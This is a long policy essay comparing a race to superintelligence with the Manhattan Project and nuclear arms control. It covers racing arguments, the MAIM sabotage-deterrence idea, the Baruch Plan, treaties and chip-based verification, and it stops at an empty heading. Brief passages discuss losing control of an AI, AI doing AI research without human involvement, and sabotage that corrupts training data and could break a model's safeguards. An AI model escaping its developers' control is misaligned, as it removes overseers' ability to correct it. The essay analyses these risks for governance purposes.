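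Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for the scientists' reasons for building it, and thinks AI developers now give similar ones. Fear of an enemy was one reason. Many scientists also believed the discovery was inevitable. James Chadwick, who later led the British mission to the Manhattan Project, realised in the spring of 1941 that some country would build a bomb sooner or later. He started taking sleeping pills, and said 28 years later that he had taken them every night since.

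Even if a technology is inevitable, people can still affect when it is built and who builds it. A developer who says "someone will build it anyway" gives a reason to expect superintelligence eventually, but not a reason to build it this year or before anyone knows how to control it.

Tallarita also found that people can understand a danger without quite believing in it. The chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience in 1904 that whoever controlled the energy in atoms could destroy the earth, but he did not think it likely. Tallarita likewise admits that he has worried about superintelligence since 2015 without changing how he lives. National pride was another motive, since governments came to treat the bomb as a mark of power.

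### The race with Germany

On the evidence available in 1940 and 1941, the Allies had good reason to think they might be behind Germany. German chemists had discovered fission, and Ord finds that the German government gave nuclear work moderate support in 1939, a year before Britain's did. The Americans were slower still. When Britain sent them its results, the head of their committee filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. The Americans took it seriously only after Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British project, flew over to find out why nobody had responded.

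In June 1942, however, the German leadership decided against a full-scale attempt to build a bomb. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay about mistaken arms races, gives three reasons. The physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Arms factories needed the workers and materials. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading scientist, could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere. Ord adds that the Germans apparently never considered a bomb that used fast neutrons, without which the reaction fizzles.

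General Groves took over the American project three months after the German decision. The United States therefore spent nearly all of the Manhattan Project's money after Germany had dropped out.

Late in 1944, Allied investigators found German papers showing that there was no bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the work so that Hitler would not have the only bomb, resigned from Los Alamos that winter. The war with Japan was still going on, and almost all of his colleagues stayed. Rotblat later wrote that the reason they gave him most often was scientific curiosity. Einstein came to regard his letter to Roosevelt as the greatest mistake of his life.

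*Are you really in a race?* argues that the scientists' mistaken belief created much of the danger they feared. Without it, the United States would have struggled to justify a project to build the bomb, especially in peacetime, and nuclear weapons might have arrived as much as a decade later. The essay speculates that governments would have had a better chance of controlling them after Stalin's death in March 1953. The ten-year figure is only a guess, since several other governments already knew a bomb might be possible.

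The scientists could have been right to start building the bomb and still have made the world more dangerous. Their clearer mistake was to continue on the old assumption that Germany was trying to build one too. A project meant to beat a rival needs a way to find out whether the rival is still competing, and the Allies made little effort to find out for most of the war.

The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1960, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, an institute that advised the Air Force, worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem and did not join the pension plan because he did not expect to live long enough to collect. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four such missiles,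 compared with about forty on the American side.

Governments have also underestimated their rivals. American officials thought the Soviets would need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets took four years. Good information about a rival can therefore show that a race is unnecessary or that it is closer than it seemed.

AI companies know much more about some of their rivals than scientists at Los Alamos knew about Germany's bomb programme, because several American companies sell competing models. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes his statement that the companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the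 chance above 10 per cent within a decade, but believed the company was trying its best. Rotblat left Los Alamos because the race had turned out to be unnecessary, whereas Coxon left a race that was plainly happening because he thought it was too dangerous.

### What did the American monopoly buy?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but at first it had very few. The usual count is nine in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later, and specialist teams had to assemble each one before anyone could use it.

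The American nuclear monopoly did not make the Soviet Union submit. Stalin kept control of eastern Europe, rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin in June 1948. The United States supplied the city by air and did not issue an atomic ultimatum. The bomb may have deterred Soviet leaders from taking greater risks, but nobody can test that.

Some people wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly while it lasted. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that even Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950. The objections to it were practical as well as moral. In May 1949 an American military committee concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not by themselves force a surrender, and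 Soviet armies could have overrun much of western Europe in the meantime.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, grant that the bomb brought the United States unparalleled international influence, but add that the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than it had ever been. After winning the race to build the bomb, the United States had a partial advantage for four years, and then its own cities were targets for decades.

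### Why superintelligence might be different

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in power large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The atomic monopoly was not such a lead, because bombs could destroy cities but could not occupy a country, find hidden weapons or invent anything. Having some bombs also did not make it much easier to build more.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up every future military invention. They distinguish two levels of advantage it could bring. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower others in most conflicts, perhaps by wrecking their infrastructure with cyberattacks, but would still fear their nuclear weapons. A country with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer need to fear those weapons. Its AI might make the ocean "transparent" so that submarines could be found, track mobile missile launchers,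 or design an effective missile defence.

An intelligence explosion could also widen a small lead. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one of them three months behind, and each doubling of capability takes half as long as the last. In the growth model this is the case where r is 2, and capability is proportional to 1/(time left before the singularity). The leader's advantage is then:

| Time left before the leader's singularity | Leader's capability compared with the follower's |
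|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.1 times |
| 6 months | 1.5 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 4 times |
| 1 week | about 14 times |

The follower is never more than three months behind, but a three-month lead becomes a larger advantage as doublings get faster. Doublings cannot keep getting faster all the way to the singularity. If they settled at one every three months, the leader would stay ahead by a factor of two for as long as the growth lasted.

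A large lead in AI might not give a country a large lead in war. One surviving submarine can destroy several cities, so a country that could destroy 95 per cent of its rival's nuclear weapons would still have good reason not to try. The political scientist James Fearon, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that people can judge whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They think humans speculating about this may be like gorillas speculating about how humans could defeat them.

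Other writers doubt that the race has a finish line. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies, rather than a sprint to build general intelligence first. If that is right, a country could fall a few months behind in building the best model and lose very little.

### The case for racing

The best-known case for the United States racing to build superintelligence is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He expected superintelligence to give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". If China got it first, he feared, the result could be a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. He also thought a lead would make AI safer. A country that was two years ahead, rather than two weeks, could spend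 some of that time on alignment during an intelligence explosion. The leading country could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

Amodei made a related argument in October 2024, that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He still wants democracies to lead but now calls for a slower pace. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He also asks why the American government would still be able to control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant.

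The argument that a lead improves safety depends on the leader pausing to use it. In the 1940s the Americans kept working at full speed after Germany had dropped out of the race, even though they were years ahead of everyone else. A company or government developing AI might do better if it committed in advance to slowing down, but a lead does not by itself provide the will to do so. Racing can also eliminate the lead it is meant to create, if rivals respond by working faster.

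### Can a race defeat its own purpose?

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept two assumptions of the argument for racing: that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. They use these assumptions to argue against racing, because if both are true, a country that races must get past three dangers.

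The rivals of a country close to building superintelligence would have strong reason to attack first. If a completed American project would leave China defenceless, Beijing might consider a limited strike on American data centres less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The project might stay secret, though Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely at the scale required. Or the rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spend time on safety.

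Spying creates another dilemma for the leader. If rivals can steal its work, they keep up with little effort, but if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

The second danger is that the country that built the AI loses control of it. An AI that could defeat the world's leading armies would then threaten that country too. Control is hardest when an AI is improving very rapidly, and this one probably would have improved that way, because slow improvement would have given rivals time to match it.

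Even if the country that got there first avoided a war and kept control of the AI, whoever commanded it would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A project meant to protect democracy from a foreign dictator could therefore allow someone at home to become a dictator. A race would also favour speed and secrecy over public oversight.

Some people accept all of this and still expect a race, because each country fears that the other will not hold back. Economists call one version of this problem a *prisoner's dilemma*: each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both lose. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a *trust dilemma* instead, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

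| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Your country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Your country races | 2 | 1 |

(Read in the usual way, their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, but their description requires this order.)

Let p be the probability that the other country holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one-ninth, so the two countries would need only modest trust in each other, and an agreement could still be useful even if inspectors missed a lot.

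The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to being the only one to race. If that value were 9, a country would need to be at least 50 per cent sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. If it were 12, racing would always be better and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman choose a low number because they think a winner would still face war, loss of control and the collapse of its own institutions. Someone confident of avoiding those dangers would choose a higher number. A leader who expected to hold the resulting power might also value winning more than ordinary citizens would.

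Researchers have not settled which game best models the AI race. In a RAND study, a prisoner's dilemma could arise between the United States and China. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment to the game could create conditions for cooperation. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

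Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a government might race despite the danger. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they regard the two outcomes as equally bad, they will build it. They would change their minds if an agreement reduced the second figure below 10 per cent. These leaders could be rational and still gamble with everyone's lives, so it is extremely important that their estimates are accurate.

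### Is China racing?

Writing in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues see three risks in an American race to superintelligence: China might win it, it might cause a war, or people might lose control of AI. Their criticism of Aschenbrenner is mainly practical. He assumed that the United States could reach superintelligence without China attacking first, and could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences. He also assumed that Washington would use its lead for safety, but they find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

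They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to a preventive attack. Many politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over apparently harmless computing. But they think governments might risk an attack if a rival's AI was visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A race could also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's advanced chips.

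Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now. They see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and behaviour do not look like an attempt to reach it first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China.

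This evidence is suggestive but not strong. A government that had started a secret project would also say little about it in public, and the Allies did not know in 1942 that Germany had given up. The uncertainty makes information about China more valuable, but it is not a reason to assume the worst. If American officials announce a race that China has not joined, they may persuade China to join it.

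### Keeping the choices open

RAND, where Ellsberg once worked on the missile gap, recommended in September 2026 that the United States avoid committing itself to any single plan. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises this "Freedom of Action" strategy. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.) RAND compares seven basic approaches:

| Approach | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| Dominance | lead AI development and suppress rivals |
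| Co-development | build safe superintelligence with a group that includes China |
| Preparedness | rely on voluntary commitments, testing and the ability to recover from accidents |
| Moratorium | seek a global halt above set limits, with checks |
| Deterrence | halt its own frontier work and stop foreign projects, by force if necessary |
| Continuity of society | build protected settlements in case everything else fails |
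| Acceleration | let markets and rapid testing produce safety |

The best choice depends on five unknowns: how close dangerous AI is, whether people can live safely alongside it, whether countries can agree to restrain it, whether one country can gain a decisive advantage, and whether governments can suppress a rival's project. Dominance makes sense only if a decisive advantage is possible, and deterrence only if governments can suppress rival projects.

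RAND therefore wants the government to prepare for several outcomes at once by funding safety research, tools for checking agreements, better knowledge of AI at home and abroad, and emergency plans. Many of these would be useful under almost any approach. Clark thinks current American policy mostly aims to speed up AI development, like spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

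Some options conflict, however. China could not easily tell whether a programme was pursuing dominance or only keeping it available, so preparing for dominance might make an agreement harder to reach. Waiting can also close options, because an agreement that is possible while no country has a clear lead may be impossible a year later. Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), puts less weight on advantage. Its strategy is meant to avoid disaster on the way to general AI, whatever path the technology takes.

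### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Hendrycks and colleagues think that no country will be allowed to win the race. They call their idea *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. They think China and the United States are already close to it. The argument runs as follows:

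1. One country starts a project that could give it control over all the others. The most worrying sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with no human help. As an illustration, they imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that each work a hundred times as fast as a person.
2. Its rivals find out, through spies, hacking or satellites.
3. They conclude that they are in danger whether the project succeeds or fails. If the country keeps control of its AI, it can dominate them. If it loses control, the AI threatens everyone.
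4. They sabotage the project before it is finished.
5. Every country expects this, so none makes the attempt.

The sabotage would begin quietly. Insiders or hackers might corrupt the training data, so that an expensive model turned out mediocre, or make chips fail more often than usual. If that did not work, a rival could openly attack the cooling systems or power supply of a data centre. Missile strikes would come next, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. Their precedent is Stuxnet, a computer program that secretly damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

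They also think a country could not protect itself well. A data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and it would still be vulnerable to spies and hackers.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in what it forbids:

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
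|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | using nuclear weapons | developing AI that could dominate rivals |
| Response | nuclear retaliation | sabotage of the project |
| Timing | after an attack | before the AI is complete |
| What a rival must detect | a nuclear attack | how close a project is to a dangerous capability |

A country can own thousands of nuclear weapons for decades without provoking the retaliation threatened under MAD, but under MAIM, rivals respond while the forbidden technology is still in development, before it has hurt anybody.

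Nuclear history gives little reason to expect a government to carry out a threat to cripple a rival's AI project. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear project in the 1940s. It seriously considered crippling the Chinese one in the early 1960s, then let China test a bomb in 1964. But a Soviet or Chinese bomb would only end an American advantage, and a government that expected a rival's AI to leave it defenceless would have a stronger motive to act.

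### Would the threats work?

A rival might not see the danger in time, because a software explosion could leave no visible sign outside the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to find out anyway, and write that a single unknown flaw in Slack or in an iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They also suggest that governments could threaten sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps carried out by an AI that examined a rival's code and reported only whether the rival was breaking the rules.

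Better spying may also weaken the deterrent. A country that can break into a rival's computers and damage a model can probably copy the model too. If the country thinks a copy would let it catch up, it may prefer to join the race than sabotage its rival.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but AI already does part of the work at the frontier labs, and its share could rise by a few per cent at a time until people were doing almost nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining such thresholds among the "wicked problems" that have no clean technical solution. In their account, a project is at risk as soon as any rival considers it unacceptable. The most nervous government would then set the limit for everyone, and it might attack a project that was no threat. Hendrycks and colleagues want transparency partly so that rivals do not sabotage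 data centres that merely serve customers.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable, which helps saboteurs avoid detection. But secret sabotage does not deter anyone if the victim mistakes it for bad luck. Once governments expect such attacks, they may also blame sabotage for ordinary training failures. Sabotage could even make an AI more dangerous, because someone who corrupts a model's training cannot be sure that this will only make the model less capable, and won't also give it worse goals or break its safeguards.

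The most serious objection is that sabotage could start the war it is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that governments should tell each other beforehand which responses to expect, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of an invasion. They also want more ways to disable a project without missiles, and data centres built far from cities in case missiles are used anyway. They compare this with how the superpowers learned to manage nuclear deterrence, including a 1972 treaty that limited missile defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable. These measures would reduce misunderstandings, but a government that correctly understood an attack might still retaliate.

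Even a successful attack might not set a rival back for long. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. A company can restore a model from a backup and move work to another data centre, so an attacker might have to strike repeatedly. MAD does not have this weakness, because a country that has lost its cities cannot recover quickly.

MAIM is more convincing as a warning to a country planning an open bid for dominance than as a system that would stay stable for decades. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend it to last that long. They expect the standoff to give countries a reason to accept inspections, because a country that can prove its project is harmless is less likely to see it sabotaged. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes starting from mutual restraint and reassurance, without threats of preventive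 war.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes that countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's AI chips. The plan would also make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, so nobody would have much of a lead to defend. Countries would have to agree to most of this before any of them felt sure of winning.

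## Could states control it by agreement?

Governments could agree on what none of them will build, instead of threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Scientists proposed an agreement on atomic energy before anyone had tested a bomb. American and Soviet diplomats began negotiating one within a year of Hiroshima, but the talks failed. The superpowers did not agree to restrict their nuclear tests until 1963.

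### Bohr's warning

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took his case for telling the Soviets about the bomb to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to President Roosevelt in August. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the diplomacy of those years, summarises his memorandum for Roosevelt, in which Bohr predicted an arms race and called for a full exchange of scientific information and some "guarantee of common security". He did not explain who would inspect whom, or what would happen to uranium and existing bombs. Bohr left the meeting with Roosevelt believing that he had made an impression, but he had mainly raised concern that he might be a security risk.

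Soviet spies were already reporting on the Manhattan Project, so telling Stalin about it would have given away less than Roosevelt thought. No one can know whether telling him would have won any trust.

The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant told the secretary of war in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. They wanted to share the science, keep the manufacturing details secret and have an international body carry out inspections. In November 1945 Bush arranged these ideas in stages. Countries would first share basic research, then open their facilities to inspectors. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only in the last stage. The order of the stages became one of the main problems in the talks that followed.

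### A plan to own the dangerous work

In early 1946 Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public electricity project, oversaw the most detailed American plan. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who wrote it. They assumed that inspections alone would not be enough, because if a country could legally run its own uranium plant, inspectors would have to keep judging how the country intended to use the product.

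They therefore proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations should own all the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous work itself. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which people wrongly believed at the time could not be used in a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would hold all of them if the system collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment.

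An equivalent for AI would be an international body that owned the largest data centres and had the sole right to train frontier models. It would face the same problem as the denatured fuel, because the chips used to serve customers can also train models.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress liked him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal plan and changed it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN's new atomic energy commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Williams (2005) calls the speech prophetic. Under his plan, no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment, which might include atomic attack. Private companies would keep control of uranium mining. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources.

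Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws.

| Proposal | What it would have controlled | Who would have made the first concession |
|---|---|---|
| Bohr, 1944 | scientific information, with few details on anything else | the United States, by revealing its project |
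| Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | all uranium and all dangerous work | both sides, with American bombs handed over last |
| Baruch, June 1946 | dangerous work, with licences or inspections for the rest | the Soviet Union, by revealing its resources |
| Gromyko, June 1946 | the weapons themselves | the United States, by destroying its bombs |

Zaidi and Dafoe call the order of steps in Baruch's plan a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have withdrawn after the survey, keeping its bombs and a map of Soviet uranium. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, their uranium and the state of their research, and that the plan required them to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue. A Soviet physicist who advised Gromyko's delegation thought that any international authority would in practice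 be American. In a RAND study cited by Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviets rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The researchers expect rivals to take the same view of any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

This explanation is right but incomplete, because a fairer plan would probably have failed too. Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors. Forty years later Gromyko was "certain" that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Many American officials, meanwhile, expected to stay ahead for years. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Ten countries voted for Baruch's plan that December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

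Zaidi and Dafoe also identify a problem that better diplomacy could not have solved. Inspections of the Soviet Union thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets for American bombers. Similarly, AI inspections thorough enough to detect a forbidden training run might expose the methods used in all the permitted ones.

One suggested change that might have made a deal on nuclear weapons possible is rough equality between the United States and the Soviet Union. Conditions are better for AI in this respect, because nobody has a monopoly on it like the one the United States had on the bomb. If governments reached an agreement before anyone built superintelligence, no country would have to give up a weapon that its rival lacked.

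### The treaties that worked

After the talks failed, the two arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. Later agreements were much more modest than Baruch's plan.

| Agreement | Year | Years after 1945 | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | 1957 | 12 | created a body that could inspect civilian nuclear sites |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | 18 | banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water |
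| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | 23 | barred most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty | 1972 | 27 | capped missile launchers and limited missile defences |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | 42 | eliminated a whole class of medium-range missiles |
| START | 1991 | 46 | cut long-range arsenals |
| Additional Protocol | 1997 | 52 | gave inspectors more power to look for secret sites |

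These agreements depended on verification, that is, on each party checking that the others were keeping their word. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors enforce the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each country declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors visit those sites, measure the material and install surveillance equipment. They also look for secret sites, mostly by following up tips from national intelligence agencies. For missile treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of their weapons and checked them with satellites and visits. About 300 stations listen for nuclear tests and sample the air for particles from them.

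Baker finds that the strongest version of each system has had no known major failure. This is encouraging, but few countries have tried to cheat, and a successful attempt would remain unknown. Earlier versions did fail. Iraq came close to a bomb while inspectors were checking only the sites it had declared, which led governments to adopt the Additional Protocol. Detecting cheating also doesn't always stop it. Inspectors found inconsistencies in North Korea's declaration in 1992, but the country left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

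Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. By then, a few hundred more warheads made little difference to either side's security, so they gave up little by accepting a limit. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would similarly stop being useful. This is a serious difficulty for any treaty that caps AI at a fixed level, because each side would give up something valuable for as long as the cap lasted. Both sides would have to fear more capable AI enough to forgo its benefits.

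### Eighteen years, or two weeks?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Only a slow takeoff would leave as much time as the nuclear treaties took. Solomonoff's example lasts four years. Four years after Hiroshima, in August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and there was still no agreement on weapons. The shortest software explosion in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* lasts roughly six weeks. Six weeks after Hiroshima, in September 1945, the United States had not yet proposed anything to the Soviets.

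However, counting from 1945 makes treaties look slower than they need to be, because for most of that time the two governments did not want one. Once they did, negotiators in Moscow finished the test ban in less than two weeks in July 1963. They were that quick because diplomats and scientists had been working on the subject since 1958. They also left out underground tests, since they couldn't agree on how many inspections were needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake.

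Governments might reach an AI agreement just as quickly if they had already worked out what to limit and how to check compliance. Setting up the checks would still take time, because inspectors can't learn in two weeks where a country keeps its chips.

### The last nuclear limits have lapsed

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, according to Good Authority, a political science site. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that no treaty now caps these weapons, for the first time since 1972.

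Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that President Putin had offered to keep informally to New START's main limits for another year. The United States let the treaty expire without formally answering. A few days later, the Russian foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. American officials want a new treaty that includes China and covers Russia's short-range weapons, which New START left out.

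On 19 November the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen. They declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China refuses three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says that the United States had no negotiations under way with Russia or China in December.

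The same governments have half a century of practice at counting missiles and have still let the limits lapse, which is a poor precedent for an AI treaty among them. The dispute over China also has a parallel in AI, where a country that is behind may see a freeze as a way to keep it behind.

### Are chips like uranium?

Nobody can make an atomic bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, so inspectors concentrate on those materials rather than on knowledge of physics. Many proposals for AI treat advanced chips the same way. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe modelled on President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and keep chips from countries that refused to join. Critics object that such a club would divide the world into haves and have-nots, a complaint many countries also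 make about the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In some ways, chips are easier to control than uranium. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. A bomb needs only a few kilograms of plutonium, whereas a large training run can take tens of thousands of chips. At up to 700 watts each, a hundred thousand Nvidia H100s can draw 70 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 58,000 American homes. Chips also go out of date within a few years, while plutonium stays usable for far longer than any treaty has lasted.

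Control over supply may not last, though. By the end of the Second World War, Britain and the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. Ord notes that this control could not have worked for long, because low-grade ore is so common. Older chips are something like low-grade ore, since a country that could not buy the best chips could use more of the older ones and pay a larger electricity bill. It could also build its own chip industry.

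Chips also give off no radiation. Inspectors can find microscopic traces of enriched uranium in a building long after the work has stopped, and can tell from them how highly the uranium was enriched. But a chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks the same as one that ran a shopping website.

A worse problem is that model weights can be copied. Nuclear inspectors take the amount of uranium a plant had at the start, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what is there. This works because nobody can duplicate uranium. It would also work for chips, but not for model weights, because a thief can take a copy and leave the original in place. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so inspectors would need to catch a forbidden model before its training ended.

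Finally, the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling. Suppose training a model with a certain ability takes 100,000 chips this year, and better algorithms cut that number to a third every year. After four years it takes about 1,200. A software explosion that improved efficiency a thousandfold would cut the original 100,000 to 100, which would fit in a few racks. Bomb designers have also learned to use less plutonium, but not nearly a thousand times less. A treaty could lower its limit each year, as Baker suggests, but the limit would eventually cover chips that universities and ordinary businesses own.

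Limits on chips would therefore work better before an intelligence explosion than during one. To stay effective, an agreement would also have to restrict research into better algorithms, and a small team can do some of that work on a modest number of chips.

### Could inspectors check what chips are doing?

Baker argues that verifying compliance with AI rules could become no harder than the kinds of verification governments have already accepted for nuclear weapons. The argument covers rules about training models on large numbers of specialised chips, such as a requirement to stop training a model that reaches a certain level of hacking ability.

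The approach builds on a 2023 proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, which works roughly as follows:

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that nobody can collect a large secret stock.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights it is working on.
3. The developer keeps a record of its training runs and commits to it in a form that it cannot alter later.
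4. Inspectors pick chips at random and check that the snapshots match the record.

Inspectors could check a sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden run used 1 per cent of a country's chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one chip used in the run about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This calculation assumes that the list of chips is complete, so tracking the chips has to come first.

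Baker considers three objections that governments and companies would probably raise, about secrecy, cost and the lack of precedents. Even the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and almost every other country has disclosed its nuclear power plants. By a rough calculation, inspecting AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less. The nuclear inspectors had no precedents either, and began with research reactors before moving on to everything else.

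All of this depends on work that Baker wanted started in advance. Engineers would have to develop ways to check chips without exposing what was on them, and governments would have to set up a small, incomplete inspection system that could grow quickly. The case is fairly convincing for today's huge training runs, but much weaker if dangerous training comes to need only a few hundred chips.

Some parts of a verification system now exist. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that can estimate which country a chip is in, partly from how long its messages take to reach Nvidia's servers. The software would help against smuggling, but it does not show what the chip is computing. The METR staff inside Anthropic are the closest equivalent to resident inspectors, but they work there by invitation, and a foreign government has little reason to rely on a report that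 the company can redact.

### The proposals of 2026

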